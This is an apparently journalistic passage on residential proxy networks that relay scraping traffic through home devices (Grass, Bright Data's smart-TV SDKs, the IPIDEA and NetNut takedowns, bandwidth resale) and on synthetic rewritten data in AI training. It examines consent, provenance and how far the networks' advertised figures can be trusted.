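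Grass can pay people in tokens whose value comes from investors' expectations instead of sales, but the amount it can pay this way is also limited. It has set aside 170 million tokens for future rewards, some of which may go to people who make content or tools. At about 37 cents each, the price implied by DefiLlama for late November 2026, these tokens are worth about $63 million, or $7.40 for each of the 8.5 million people. Investors and the company's own contributors hold rights to 472 million tokens.

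A petabyte a day for a year is 365 million gigabytes, so $17 million works out at under 5 cents a gigabyte, about a tenth of the cheapest advertised price for a residential proxy. Perhaps large customers pay far less, or much of the traffic is testing and collection that nobody has bought. The volume may also be overstated.

### The case for asking and paying

In its February 2025 press release, Grass argues that households are already relaying scrapers' traffic without knowing it. Proxy companies pay developers to put their code into free apps, a practice the next section covers in smart TVs, and bury the permission in the terms and conditions. Andrej Radonjic, a co-founder of Wynd Labs, said that bandwidth "has been stolen from you" in this way. Grass argues that if customers are going to use home connections regardless, it is better for the owners to know, agree and get a share. It also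 argues that smaller AI labs need a source of data that doesn't require paying their rivals, since the largest technology firms can draw on platforms they own.

Synthient's findings support the claim about consent. Its researchers sampled how Grass' software asks for agreement in practice and rated the software's risk as low. Users install it to share bandwidth. They sign up for an account, can see whether it is connected and can pause it. Synthient also found no confirmed reseller offering access to the network. A person who installs Grass is in a much better position than the owner of a television that came with proxy malware.

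It is less clear that Grass reduces hidden proxying. That would require customers to leave the hidden networks, and the company's sales pitch could just as easily attract new customers. Chris Nguyen, Wynd's chief technology officer, told DL News that Grass offers access from a million addresses at once "in a way that is really difficult to shut out". This makes it harder for site operators to block visitors they don't want. The carers' forum in the earlier example blocked data-centre addresses to keep AI crawlers out, and traffic sent through a paid, willing household gets past that block as well as traffic sent through a hijacked one. Noda defends the practice on the grounds that the traffic "genuinely represents distributed human browsing activity", but a server starts each request, and the person whose address it carries may not be browsing at the time.

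### What a proof of retrieval can prove

Grass presents its planned record as an answer to the provenance problem. As Nguyen described the idea in Blockworks' *Wynd Network raises $3.5M from Polychain, Tribe and more*, the company would link each dataset to the requests that produced it and publish only a short summary, because no blockchain could hold the scraped data itself.

The summary is called a Merkle root. A hash function turns any file into a short string, and changing one character of the file changes the string completely. The system hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one string is left. Once that string is on the blockchain, any change to a record produces a detectable mismatch. Proving that one record belongs to a set of a million takes only 20 further hashes. The documentation also describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a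 statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so a buyer could check a session without seeing all of it.

If this worked, a buyer could check that a dataset had not changed since collection. Nguyen worried that interested parties might pay scrapers to slant the data. In the earlier example, the developer who trained on Ines's post had no reliable record of the page's address or the date it was fetched, and a system like this could supply both.

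The record's reliability depends on the honesty of Grass' validator. Web encryption authenticates data with keys that both ends of the connection share, so anyone holding those keys, as the validator does, can produce a message that passes the check. The proofs could catch tampering by a user's device, which has no keys, but a dishonest validator could invent a page and produce a valid proof for it. The company acknowledges that the validator currently relies on "its own security assumptions" and gets no protection from the blockchain. A committee of independent validators would reduce this risk, if Grass sets one up.

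Even a perfect proof would establish only that certain bytes came from a certain address at a certain time. For Ines's post, it would show the forum's address, the date of 10 June and the text, but nothing about the forum's refusal on 1 May, Ines, or the father whose illness the post describes.

A served page is weak evidence that a site consented to the request, even when the visitor gives its real name. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that among sites whose robots.txt barred the crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants, 62% served those crawlers anyway. Of the refusals these crawlers met, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt did not bar them. When a request appears to come from a household, the site has not had the chance to decide whether to serve a scraper.

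A record of permission would need the site's robots.txt from when the page was fetched and the user agent the scraper gave, because robots.txt sets rules by user agent. Owners also state their wishes in other places. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) mentions terms of service, metadata and watermarks in individual files. The record would also need the customer and the purpose, since a forum might allow search but refuse training. Grass could supply some of this with the system it has described, by fetching robots.txt through the same validator and hashing it alongside the page. Buyers could then discard pages from sites that had refused. Grass may choose not to do this, because it would be publishing evidence of how often it scraped sites against their owners' wishes.

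Author consent is harder to establish because most pages carry no statement from the writer, but it is possible where a licence exists. Grass, LAION and Ontocord built the VALID dataset from 720,000 YouTube videos published under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit. VALID is 14 terabytes, an amount the network collects in about seven minutes at 3 petabytes a day.

The documentation describes the planned ledger as an immutable structure that hosts the full datasets. A ledger built that way would keep Ines's post even though she deleted it in September.

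### What the device owner agrees to

People who install Grass know that strangers' requests will use their connection, but what they learn about those requests depends on which page they read. The Chrome listing says that "verified institutions" need bandwidth to improve their online services, and does not mention scraping or AI. The FAQ describes the network as scraping AI training data. Grass' 2025 article gives checking prices and advertisements as examples, and Grass' *Beyond AI* calls price scraping the highest-volume use of residential proxy networks. Someone who joined to help open-source AI could therefore end up relaying one shop's checks on a competitor's prices.

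Many users probably heard about Grass from a friend who stood to earn a referral reward. Trend Micro, a security company, observed in 2023 that people who write tutorials on "passive income" apps often earn money from referrals. An article by Grass gives users ready-made answers for sceptical friends, and users earn points if those friends join.

Users cannot easily find out which sites their device contacts. According to the FAQ, none of the requests "will be visible to you". The device receives each packet's destination, so a technically skilled owner could identify the sites by monitoring outgoing connections. That would not reveal the pages, the customer or the purpose, and Own Your Mind notes that users have no control over what Grass scrapes through their connection. Other people in the home have not agreed to any of this, but they share the address and would also be affected if a site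 blocked it or the internet provider objected. Synthient, despite its low rating, lists the provider's rules as a remaining risk.

Other paid networks describe the arrangement with varying candour. Honeygain's *AI Gateway Privacy Policy*, which covers code inside partners' apps, states that the user's device becomes an "exit node" for third parties' requests. The terms of MystNodes, which recruits devices for the Mysterium network, say that operators consent to other users using their equipment and "may" receive compensation. PacketStream and IPRoyal also pay people to share bandwidth. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* reports that devices its team ran for both networks relayed 2,584 of the team's own test requests, sent through proxy services that anyone willing to pay could have used. Grass vets its customers, which may make its traffic safer. According to DL News, Trend Micro's analysis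 of several bandwidth-sharing apps found mostly legitimate traffic, but also bulk registration of social media accounts and scraping of databases of personal information.

Grass does not publish the names of those customers. Own Your Mind reports about 20, which the company says include the largest AI labs, and Synthient warns that the lack of public information about them may create regulatory risk. Without the names, a user cannot decline to work for a particular company, and a publisher cannot check whether a developer that obeys robots.txt with its own crawler buys the same pages from Grass. If the carers' forum traced a suspicious visit to a Grass user's home, the user could truthfully say they did not know who sent it. The forum would have to get the name from Grass, perhaps through a court. Nguyen told DL News that the team has "total visibility over everything buyers do on the network".

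## Smart-TV apps that share the owner's internet connection

People who install Grass know they are joining a network that uses their internet connection. The owner of a smart TV can end up in a similar network by installing a solitaire game or a fish-tank screensaver. Proxy companies pay some makers of television apps to embed their proxy SDKs, packages of code that turn the device into an exit node. Most of the proxy SDKs that researchers found in television apps in 2026 came from Bright Data, an Israeli company that rents out home connections and sells datasets scraped through them.

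### From a free VPN to a Pac-Man game

According to Mnemonic, a Norwegian security firm, Bright Data started in 2014 as Luminati Networks, a division of the free VPN service Hola. People used Hola to watch other countries' Netflix catalogues. In return, their own connections carried other people's traffic, which some of them did not realise. Luminati sold access to those connections. In recent years Bright Data has added a consent screen for device owners and identity checks for customers.

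Television apps offer viewers a similar bargain. Bright Data tells developers to decide when the consent screen appears and to change the app for people who accept, for example by removing advertisements or unlocking paid features. The developer starts earning as soon as a user opts in. Sutter (2026) reports in *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies* that players of a Pac-Man game for Samsung televisions could keep the advertisements or let the app use the television's connection for web indexing. The payment is especially attractive to developers of clocks and screensavers, which advertisements would spoil.

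Televisions also suit the proxy company because they stay plugged in and on Wi-Fi. Relaying traffic doesn't drain a battery or run up a mobile bill that might alert the owner.

### Inside Bright Data's code

The independent researcher buchodi (2026) reverse-engineered the SDK's iOS version and published the results with the security firm Include Security in *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node*. The analysis draws on the SDK's code, 30 days of traffic captured from a device running apps that contain it, and settings that Bright Data's servers send to anyone who requests them. Television versions may use different settings.

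After a user accepts the prompt, the SDK opens a persistent connection to a Bright Data server. The server sends the device its public IP address, assigns a session identifier and keeps checking the device's battery, its data use and whether it is idle. If the address has a poor reputation, the device gets no work. Otherwise, the server sends it an instruction whenever a customer's job needs a home connection. On the exit node that Mnemonic ran in its lab, the SDK then relayed the encrypted traffic much as Grass's software does.

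Under the Apple settings, a device counts as "idle" if its battery is at 20% or more and its processor and memory are not too busy, even if the screen is on or the owner is on a phone call. It can therefore relay traffic while its owner is reading on it.

The amount of data each device may carry is less clear. One setting allows 200 GB a month over Wi-Fi. Separate country limits allow 500 MB a month in most of the world, 30 GB in Uzbekistan and Oman, and 250 MB in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The country limits may be meant for mobile data, though buchodi reads the 500 MB limit as applying to home internet as well. At the average visit size in the Duke University logs, 500 MB is about 6,000 visits a month, and 200 GB is about 2.4 million, or nearly one a second. A typical device may carry far less than these limits allow.

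The prompt in Petflix, an app for Roku televisions, gave viewers little idea of such volumes. It said Bright Data would "occasionally" use their device and IP address to download public web data, and that they would see fewer advertisements in return. It also promised that Bright Data would collect no personal information except the IP address, which the company's customers pay to use.

A user's privacy settings may not cover this traffic. On Apple devices, the SDK ties its connection directly to the Wi-Fi or mobile network, so the relayed traffic bypasses the owner's active VPN. It does this for the same commercial reason that Grass bars VPNs. But people often use a VPN to keep their home IP address out of strangers' logs, and the SDK exposes that address. A household can still stop the relaying by blocking Bright Data's server names at its router.

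Relaying also creates a risk inside the home, since a television can reach the printer, the cameras and the router's settings page. Bright Data's SDK refuses to contact a list of private network addresses. Sutter found no comparable list in the samples from two other suppliers, Massive and Honeygain, so protection in those cases depends on the companies' own filtering. The proxy companies told KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, that they have technical measures to keep customers from reaching other devices in the home.

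### What 2,058 apps can prove

Spur, a company that sells data for spotting proxies, downloaded 6,038 apps for LG and Samsung televisions, unpacked them and searched the files for code it had already confirmed was part of a proxy SDK. It found such code in 2,058 apps, about a third. KrebsOnSecurity puts the shares at more than 42% of LG's apps and more than a quarter of Samsung's.

Bright Data published 367 of the 2,058 apps under slight variations of its name, and Honeygain published another 16. Sutter describes some of these apps as thin games, screensavers and utilities that exist mainly to run the SDK. Bright Data says it reviews and approves each consent screen before an app is released. For its own apps, Bright Data both approves the screen and gains when viewers accept.

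Some news coverage claimed more than Spur had measured. Keverenge (2026), in *Samsung follows LG in killing Smart TV apps*, wrote that over 42% of LG's apps "secretly shared home bandwidth". PPC Land, an advertising trade site, corrected a similar headline in November 2026. Spur searched files but did not measure traffic, so it could not determine how many televisions relayed data.

Mnemonic's study shows how much those two numbers could differ. Its researchers gained full control of a Samsung television, partly by removing its memory chip and reading it directly, and then examined games from Play.Works, a publisher that claims to be in more than 400 million homes. One, a Pac-Man game that Samsung had recommended as an "Editor's Choice", contained Bright Data's SDK, but the code was dormant. Each Play.Works game requests its settings from the publisher's server when it starts, and one setting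 switches the SDK on. That setting was on for a football version of the number puzzle 2048 but absent for Pac-Man. When the SDK was on, the player saw a consent screen, and relaying began only if the player accepted.

Most Play.Works games had the SDK switched off when Mnemonic looked. By then, proxies in television apps were in the news, and Mnemonic could not tell whether the publisher had recently switched the SDK off in some games. Spur's scan would count all of these games, as well as a clock app that nobody had installed. Even opt-ins seem to overstate activity, since Bright Data's help page *LG WebOS SDK* includes an answer for developers who ask why they have fewer active devices than opt-ins. However, Spur's scan could miss an SDK that Spur had not yet identified, or one that an app loads from a server after installation.

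Spur estimated in July 2026 that Bright Data's whole network, across all kinds of devices, had about 9.5 million exit nodes. The company has advertised more than 400 million home IP addresses. Both figures could be right, since one device may use many addresses over time. Neither gives the number of televisions, and PPC Land notes that LG and Samsung have not published how many households accepted a prompt.

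Mnemonic also recorded the names of the websites that its exit node contacted. Much of the traffic went to LinkedIn and online shops, which fits Bright Data's business of selling ready-made datasets. Requests to an online books site at the University of Pennsylvania may have been for collecting AI training data. Mnemonic considered most of the traffic legitimate on the surface, though it saw only a tiny part of the network's total.

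### Whoever has the remote

In its defence, Bright Data told KrebsOnSecurity that each device owner "opts in through a dedicated screen and receives value in return", that it vets every customer, and that the accounting firm PwC has audited its practices twice. The evidence supports much of this. Mnemonic saw the consent screen appear when the SDK activated, and found nothing hidden the way malware is. The three consent screens that Sutter examined all disclosed that relaying could continue after the viewer closed the app. Users who dislike the exchange can decline and watch advertisements, and many people would probably choose fewer advertisements even if they fully understood the terms. An audit could confirm that the screen appears and that Bright Data checks its customers, but it would be harder to show what users understood when they agreed.

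The person who accepts may not be the owner, since anyone with the remote can do it. Mnemonic thought a child might accept just to get back to the game. The football game's settings give it a G rating, which in the United States normally means suitable for all ages. As with Grass, the rest of the household has not agreed, and here that may include the adult who holds the internet contract. The person who sees a prompt on a phone is usually its owner, but a living-room television has several users and often no login to tell them apart.

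The stated purpose is also vague. The Petflix prompt's "approved business-related use cases" could cover price checks, advertising checks or collecting text for a language model. "Web indexing" suggests a search engine. Some people would accept price checks but refuse to help collect text for a language model. Ines might own such a television, and it could be copying other people's posts for an AI developer while her forum tries to keep AI crawlers out. To refuse, she would need to know that AI training was among the uses.

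Viewers can withdraw easily if they remember having agreed. Bright Data requires developers to include a simple way to opt out, for example in the app's settings menu. Deleting the app also stops the relaying, but closing it does not. Sutter objects that the apps ask only once, so a viewer who accepted during set-up may have no reason to look for the opt-out a year later. Bright Data's pitch to developers describes the SDK as "working quietly in the background", which avoids disturbing the viewer but also makes the agreement easy to forget.

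A prompt that met these objections would have to state that strangers' requests will leave the house under the family's IP address, name AI training if customers use the network for it, and give the monthly data limit as a number. It would need an adult's approval, perhaps through the PIN that many televisions already use for purchases, and would repeat the question every few months. The television's own settings could list every app that relays traffic, with a switch beside each. LG already makes developers declare whether an app uses the microphone or camera, so requiring a similar declaration for relaying would have been a small change. Fewer people would accept on those terms, so the SDK would be less profitable for everyone who sells or embeds it.

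### The bans

LG and Samsung prohibited the practice instead of regulating the consent prompt. In July 2026, about a month after Spur's report, LG told KrebsOnSecurity that it was working with developers to remove proxy functions and would suspend the apps of those who did not comply. Until then, developers had some reason to think LG approved, because Bright Data had assured them that LG reviewed each app, and Sutter found that neither LG nor Samsung had a public rule against proxy SDKs. Amazon already prohibited apps that provide proxy services to third parties. Roku reportedly barred Bright Data's SDK too, and apps containing it disappeared from Roku's store after a reporter contacted the company.

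By the end of November, LG had written the ban into its *Privacy Guideline* for developers, which forbids code that uses the television, its IP address or its bandwidth for proxying, crawling, scraping or similar services that benefit the developer or anyone else. The ban covers apps already in the store, and it applies even if the user consents or the arrangement is described as ad reduction, a reward or "AI data collection". Developers must also disclose the third-party SDKs they include, and LG can suspend the accounts of those who break the rules.

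Samsung followed on 3 August, the day Mnemonic published its findings. It told TechCrunch that it had already restricted new apps with proxy functions, was introducing a policy banning proxy SDKs, and was working to find and remove such apps already in its store. PPC Land notes that Samsung set no date for finishing the removals. Around the same time, Google disrupted NetNut, another residential proxy network (see the next section).

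Enforcement will be difficult because many television apps load their content from the publisher's server, so the publisher can change an app after the store has approved it. The Pac-Man game in Samsung's store, for example, is about 20 lines of code that load the real game from the Play.Works server. LG signs each approved app so that a television can detect tampering, but the signature does not cover anything the app downloads later. Scanning would still catch simpler cases, such as the Pac-Man package, which contained Bright Data's files and declared a background service. A reviewer could reasonably question why a game needs a service that keeps running after the player leaves.

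LG's rule also takes a choice away from owners who understood the exchange and liked it. A commenter on the KrebsOnSecurity article asked why LG should limit what people do with a television they paid for. The best answer is probably that LG cannot tell a willing owner from a child, so it has to set one rule for both. Someone who wants to sell bandwidth can still install Grass on a computer, where the software's purpose is plain.

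The bans may change little for website operators. Bright Data's SDK also runs on Windows and Apple's mobile devices, so a scraper that loses access to televisions can use laptops or phones in other homes.

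## IPIDEA and NetNut: how home connections are pooled and resold

Proxy companies buy capacity from one another and sell it under their own names, so a customer who rents a home connection from one company may get a device that another company recruited. Much of the evidence for this came out in 2026, when Google and its partners disrupted two of the largest networks, IPIDEA in January and NetNut in July.

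### Two takedowns

IPIDEA, a Chinese company, advertised 6.1 million home IP addresses, according to The Hacker News (2026). A device in a network like IPIDEA's gets instructions on which requests to relay from a server, which it usually finds through a domain name stored in its code. Google took legal action to take down dozens of these domains, which cut devices off from their instructions but left the software installed. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google also found more than 600 Android apps containing IPIDEA's code and set Play Protect, Android's built-in security scanner, to warn users and remove the apps.

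Some owners had bought devices with the proxy software preinstalled or downloaded apps that hid it, while others had knowingly installed it for the money. IST reports that very few devices in residential proxy networks in general carry malware. Most run ordinary-looking software that also relays traffic, which means many owners chose to install the software without realising it did this.

NetNut belonged to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq. In May 2026 scrapers repeatedly disrupted websites hosted by the security firm Qurium, with requests spread evenly over more than 1.4 million addresses. While investigating, Qurium found domains that controlled Popa, proxy software common on cheap, unofficial Android TV boxes. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Synthient then found Popa devices forwarding traffic from NetNut's customers. On 2 July the FBI and IRS criminal investigators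 seized hundreds of domains, and Google disabled the accounts NetNut used to send instructions. Alarum's shares lost two-thirds of their value within about a week, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

Google estimates that NetNut had at least 2 million devices. The network operator Lumen counted 1.5 to 2.5 million Popa addresses a day. Nokia's security researchers thought the total could be far higher, since they saw 750,000 in a day while watching only 26 of at least 359 relay servers.

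Synthient examined more than 20 publishers of apps containing Popa and saw none of them ask for consent, although newer versions of the code can. Moishi Kramer, NetNut's head of research and development, told Krebs on Security that Kramer's former company designed Popa to run only after the user agreed. The company later sold and licensed the code, and Kramer said a developer "has no control" over what buyers do with it. Alarum rejected the word "botnet", which implies control of devices without their owners' permission, and said NetNut puts significant emphasis on notice and consent. But if Kramer is right that developers have no control over how buyers use their code, NetNut could not vouch for the consent of households whose devices ran Popa.

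### Who was using them

In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 of the hacking groups it tracks using IPIDEA's addresses, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The groups used the addresses to get into victims' cloud services and to try common passwords on many accounts. In one week of June, Google saw 316 clusters of attackers using suspected NetNut addresses.

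These counts show that criminals and spies used both networks, but not what share of the traffic was criminal. A group that made ten login attempts counts the same as one that made ten million. Some groups may also have bought access from another seller whose pool included the same addresses.

Google says more broadly that proxy networks "are overwhelmingly misused by bad actors", as quoted in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026). That may depend on what counts as misuse. Krebs on Security describes NetNut's traffic as mostly abusive, and lists mass content scraping alongside advertising fraud and account theft. A company collecting public pages for a language model would object to that grouping, though a forum that had blocked the company might accept it.

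### One pool, many brands

A reseller buys bandwidth from another proxy network and sells it on. White-labelling means selling it under the reseller's own brand, so customers don't see the original supplier. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage, as saying that IPIDEA approached other proxy companies with bulk discounts. Some resellers combine the bandwidth they buy with bandwidth from their own devices.

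Brand names are therefore a poor guide to a proxy network's size or ownership. In October 2025 Spur ranked IPIDEA fifth among proxy networks, with 3.2 million addresses. ABCProxy, which Brundage lists as an IPIDEA brand, ranked third, and Yilu Proxy, which Spur treats as IPIDEA, ranked tenth. If the three networks' addresses don't overlap, they total 14 million, more than the 11.9 million Spur attributed to top-ranked Bright Data, which called that count greatly overstated.

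IPinfo, a company that collects data on IP addresses, measured how far the pools overlap, as reported in iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*. Across all residential proxy networks, 46% of addresses were in more than one provider's pool at the same time, and some were in as many as 101. IPIDEA's affiliates shared 74–88% of addresses with at least 11 other services.

This is why shutting down one brand does not take its devices off the market. After the January action, the number of active addresses at two IPIDEA brands, 922Proxy and PyProxy, fell by more than 99.8%. But their servers stayed up, and IPinfo could still collect data by connecting to them directly instead of through the missing domain names. Brundage says that NetNut became much more popular after IPIDEA's fall, and IPIDEA itself kept operating by reselling other companies' proxies. Google has seen other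 operators respond the same way, buying capacity from competitors when they lose their own devices.

A single device can also relay traffic for several proxy companies. In November 2026 Google and its partners broke up XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Google blamed a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, for putting malware on the boxes. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that infected devices routinely downloaded proxy SDKs from several providers, including NetNut, EarnFM and Honeygain. Seizing NetNut's domains would stop such a box from relaying for NetNut, but the box could keep relaying for the others.

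### An address is not a device

Two pools can list the same address without sharing a device. A laptop and a television behind one home router have the same public address. Some internet providers put many customers behind a single address, and an address can pass from one household to another between two measurements. These coincidences could account for part of the 46%. But they are unlikely to produce an 88% overlap with one competitor, which suggests the two services draw on a common supply.

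Layer3 Intel's *Residential Proxies Detected on White House Network* (2026) reports that the firm's test requests came out through the White House's network 236 times in 30 days, using six addresses and 28 different proxy services. *Want to Rent an Internet Address at the White House?* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Synthient linked the activity it saw to several Windows computers running software from one provider, Infatica. Staff are unlikely to have installed proxy code from 28 companies, so resale is the likelier explanation. But Layer3 Intel cautions that its data show only the exit addresses, not the device or person behind them.

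The industry's size is also hard to judge from address counts. IPinfo saw nearly 79 million addresses from six providers in 90 days, but the number of devices may be far smaller. Advertised figures are even less reliable. IPIDEA advertised about a million proxies in Australia and New Zealand, while Synthient saw 50,902 IPIDEA addresses there in a week.

### A certificate that covers most of the traffic

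An invented case shows how resale affects a promise of consent. The vendor that copied Ines's forum post has assured its client, an AI developer, that every household relaying the traffic agreed to do so. The vendor relies on a proxy company, Alder, which recruits devices through an app with a clear consent screen, keeps a dated record of each acceptance and has an auditor's report confirming this.

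The vendor orders 10 terabytes of traffic, or about 120 million page visits at the average size in the Duke University logs. Alder's devices can carry only 7 terabytes in the countries the vendor wants, so Alder buys the other 3 from a competitor, Birch. It pays Birch 60 cents a gigabyte, a price Brundage says some resellers charge, and bills the vendor its usual $2. For those 3 terabytes, Alder spends $1,800 and collects $6,000. Birch's pool includes TV boxes that came with proxy software already installed, and one of them fetches Ines's post.

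A year later the developer asks for proof that the owner of that box agreed. Each party has some records:

| Party | What it can produce | Proof of the owner's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | The household's IP address and the time | None |
| Vendor | Alder's invoice and certificate | Alder's general promise |
| Alder | A log showing that it passed the request to Birch, if it kept one | None for this box |
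| Birch | The box's identifier | None, because nobody asked |

The evidence of consent ends where Alder passes a request to Birch. The vendor cannot see this happen, because its scraper connects only to Alder's gateway and the invoice looks the same for all 120 million visits. The audit doesn't reveal it either, because the 37 million visits that went through Birch left no acceptance records to check. An auditor might check a thousand of the acceptance records Alder does have and find every one genuine.

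The developer could test the supplier by sending sample requests through Alder to its own server and comparing the addresses they arrive from with trackers' lists of known botnet addresses. Many matches would justify questioning the supplier closely, although a few could occur because neighbours share an address.

A supplier that never buys from competitors can still be wrong about consent. Krebs on Security notes that a botnet's operators can force infected devices to install an SDK and collect the fees that proxy companies pay for installations. The company then sees a new device and perhaps a record of consent that no person gave. The XCPE boxes may be an example. Honeygain belongs to Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company that presents itself as an ethical provider. It is unclear whether it knew where these installations came from, and it did not respond to Krebs. Brundage said the same malware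 distributed software for Grass, whose founder had denied in 2025 any link to the maker of another TV box.

### How much of the demand comes from AI

Proxy trackers believe that AI companies are driving the growth, as Brundage told iTnews. Riley Kilmer, a co-founder of Spur, told Krebs on Security that scrapers gathering text for language models use residential proxies when a site restricts access, for instance by requiring a login. Brundage's and Kilmer's firms both sell proxy-detection tools, so they benefit from concern about proxies, but they also watch this traffic every day.

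Their growth figures are weaker. Kilmer called Spur's count of 250 million proxy addresses in 90 days "insane", but Krebs corrected the article four days later because earlier Spur numbers had mixed home devices with proxies that only borrow an internet provider's addresses. Bright Data and Oxylabs both denied growing at anywhere near the suggested rate.

Brundage largely attributes falling prices to botnets such as IPIDEA. If demand is also growing, the supply of devices must have grown even faster. A data vendor that picks the cheapest seller is then more likely to use devices whose owners never consented.

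NetNut and other sellers have also rebranded themselves as infrastructure for AI scraping, which at least indicates whom they hope to attract. Investors seem to see a market there too. In July 2026 the private equity firm Warburg Pincus (2026) invested $130 million in Oxylabs at a valuation of $3.6 billion. The Next Web's *Lithuania’s Oxylabs raises $130M from Warburg Pincus at a $3.6bn valuation* gives its annual recurring revenue as $350 million, about twenty times what Grass earned in 2025. Oxylabs relaunched under the name Source in October.

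That averages roughly $1,000 a year from each of 350,000 customers, and the valuation is about ten times revenue. The announcement mentions "AI company customers" without naming any or saying how much they spend, and lists cybersecurity, e-commerce and finance as the industries Oxylabs serves. Its chief executive pitches the company as a supplier to AI agents that need live web pages, which is closer to retrieval than to collecting training data. So the valuation is much better evidence of what investors expect from AI than of who has been paying until now.

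Website operators can describe the scraping they see but can seldom identify who ordered it. Krebs on Security reported that more than 90% of the academic repositories that answered a 2025 survey had encountered aggressive bots, usually more than once a week, but the survey doesn't establish who sent them. Qurium traced the scrapers it investigated to a proxy network but didn't learn who had hired the network. The most direct evidence linking an AI product to residential proxies is still an experiment by Fayolle and colleagues, which found two browsing agents using them, though those agents were fetching pages for users.

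Very little is known about which AI developers buy access to home connections. iTnews names one seller, Olostep, which markets web crawling to AI companies and offers app makers Mellowtel, an SDK that turns users' connections into proxies. Perplexity said it uses neither Olostep nor Mellowtel. An AI company could truthfully deny renting proxies while buying datasets from a vendor that rents them. Reddit's lawsuit against Oxylabs and other scraping firms, covered in a later section, may reveal some customers' names.

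### The case for residential proxies

Websites often show different content depending on the visitor's location, and many block data-centre addresses, so a company that wants to see what the public sees may need a home connection. Help Net Security lists price comparison, market research, fraud checks, app testing and security research among the legal uses. A journalist could use a home connection to check whether a shop charges more in one city than another, or what a government site shows readers inside the country. Pathfinder used home connections to study censorship, and Layer3 Intel found the White House addresses by buying ordinary proxy access.

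The better providers also argue that they should not be blamed for the practices of the worst. Krebs on Security reports that even Spur distinguishes Bright Data and Oxylabs from most of their rivals, because they hold video calls with all customers and forbid resale. Spur said that some NetNut resellers required only a throwaway email address and $5 in cryptocurrency. If regulators drove the careful companies out of business, much of their trade would probably go to such resellers. Oxylabs also maintains that no company should claim ownership of public data that doesn't belong to it.

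This is a good argument against treating every provider alike. But a video call checks the customer, not the household whose connection is being resold. The evidence from XCPE suggests that a company could be strict about its customers while its code ran on devices whose owners had never heard of it.

### Proposals for regulating the networks

IST suggested three areas for policymakers in February 2026: helping app stores and retailers identify proxy software, mapping the business relationships between proxy sellers and the firms that supply devices, and clarifying which legal powers already allow authorities to disrupt a network. Google wants regulation that holds proxy providers accountable, according to SC World. Google has also asked internet providers and other platforms to block the servers that control infected devices. It has concluded that future actions must target several connected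 providers at once.

Retailers matter here because the unofficial TV boxes run outside Google's app store, so a ban on proxy apps in the store doesn't affect them. Product testing also has limits. Google requires Android manufacturers to pass security tests, but Videostrong got round them by loading its malware when the owner first switched the box on. Google says it has since fixed that weakness.

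Acting against several providers at once would make it harder for a damaged network to refill its pool from a competitor, but a data buyer would still not know whose devices it had rented. For the buyer to know, the proxy seller would have to name its suppliers and pass on a record of each device owner's consent. Sellers have a commercial reason to resist, since a customer who learns that Alder's spare capacity comes from Birch can buy from Birch directly for 60 cents.

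## Synthetic data: when scraped pages are rewritten or replaced by model output

In the earlier example, the vendor sold an AI developer a verbatim copy of Ines's forum post. The developer could instead have had a model rewrite the post and trained on the new version. It could also have trained on text that a model wrote without a source page, or on answers collected from another company's model, which is called distillation. Developers call all of this synthetic data. A site's robots.txt file applies only to pages at its own address, and model-written text has no web address, so a developer can't use robots.txt to filter it out of a dataset.

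### Rewriting pages before training

Developers filter crawled pages heavily because poor text makes worse models, but this may leave too little text for a full training run. *RePro* (2025) describes a way to make up the shortfall. Software scores each page in a web collection and keeps the best ones. A language model called the rephraser follows an instruction to rewrite pages from the collection, and the software scores the rewrites and discards the weak ones. The developer then trains on the remaining originals and rewrites together.

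The instruction given to the rewriting model can change a page considerably. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested two instructions on pages from Common Crawl. One was to rewrite the page in clear, well-organised English in the style of Wikipedia. The other was to present its information as questions and answers, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) popularized the method in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had a freely available model rewrite pages from C4, and a model trained on both the rewrites and the originals learned about three times as fast as one trained on the originals alone. Longpre and colleagues found that C4 contains a lot of text from sites whose terms restricted crawling.

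Later projects are much larger. Developers measure text in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, which are unrelated to the tokens Grass pays. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker Nvidia, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. RePro's team trained a fairly small rephraser and used it to rewrite 72 billion tokens of web text. Test models trained on a mixture of the original and rewritten text scored 4.7% to 14% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the originals alone.

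Developers still need scraped pages despite these gains. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compared more than 1,000 models and found that the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%, with ordinary web pages making up the rest. Rewriting also requires source pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents rewriting as an answer to the limits of the crawlable web, and tests how the instruction, the size of the rewriting model and the choice of source pages affect the trained model's performance.

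Rewriting can also bring in pages that a developer would otherwise have dropped. A quality filter would typically reject a rambling forum post with spelling mistakes, but the post may pass once a model has tidied it up.

### Textbooks without a source page

A developer can also ask a model to write new text, such as a textbook chapter on photosynthesis, and repeat this millions of times with different topics and intended readers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, did this for *Cosmopedia* (2024), a collection of about 25 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts and stories. To vary the results, it built most of the prompts around samples of web pages, so much of the generated text was still based on someone's page.

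Synthetic text draws on the web even when the prompt contains no web sample, because the model that writes it learned from crawled text. If a site refused AI crawlers in 2025, a model that finished training in 2023 may have learned from its articles even if the developer obeyed every robots.txt file it met. Those articles can influence a chapter the model writes on photosynthesis, along with thousands of other pages, and nobody could work out how much each one contributed. It's hard to say that the chapter gets around the site's refusal in any sense the site could act on.

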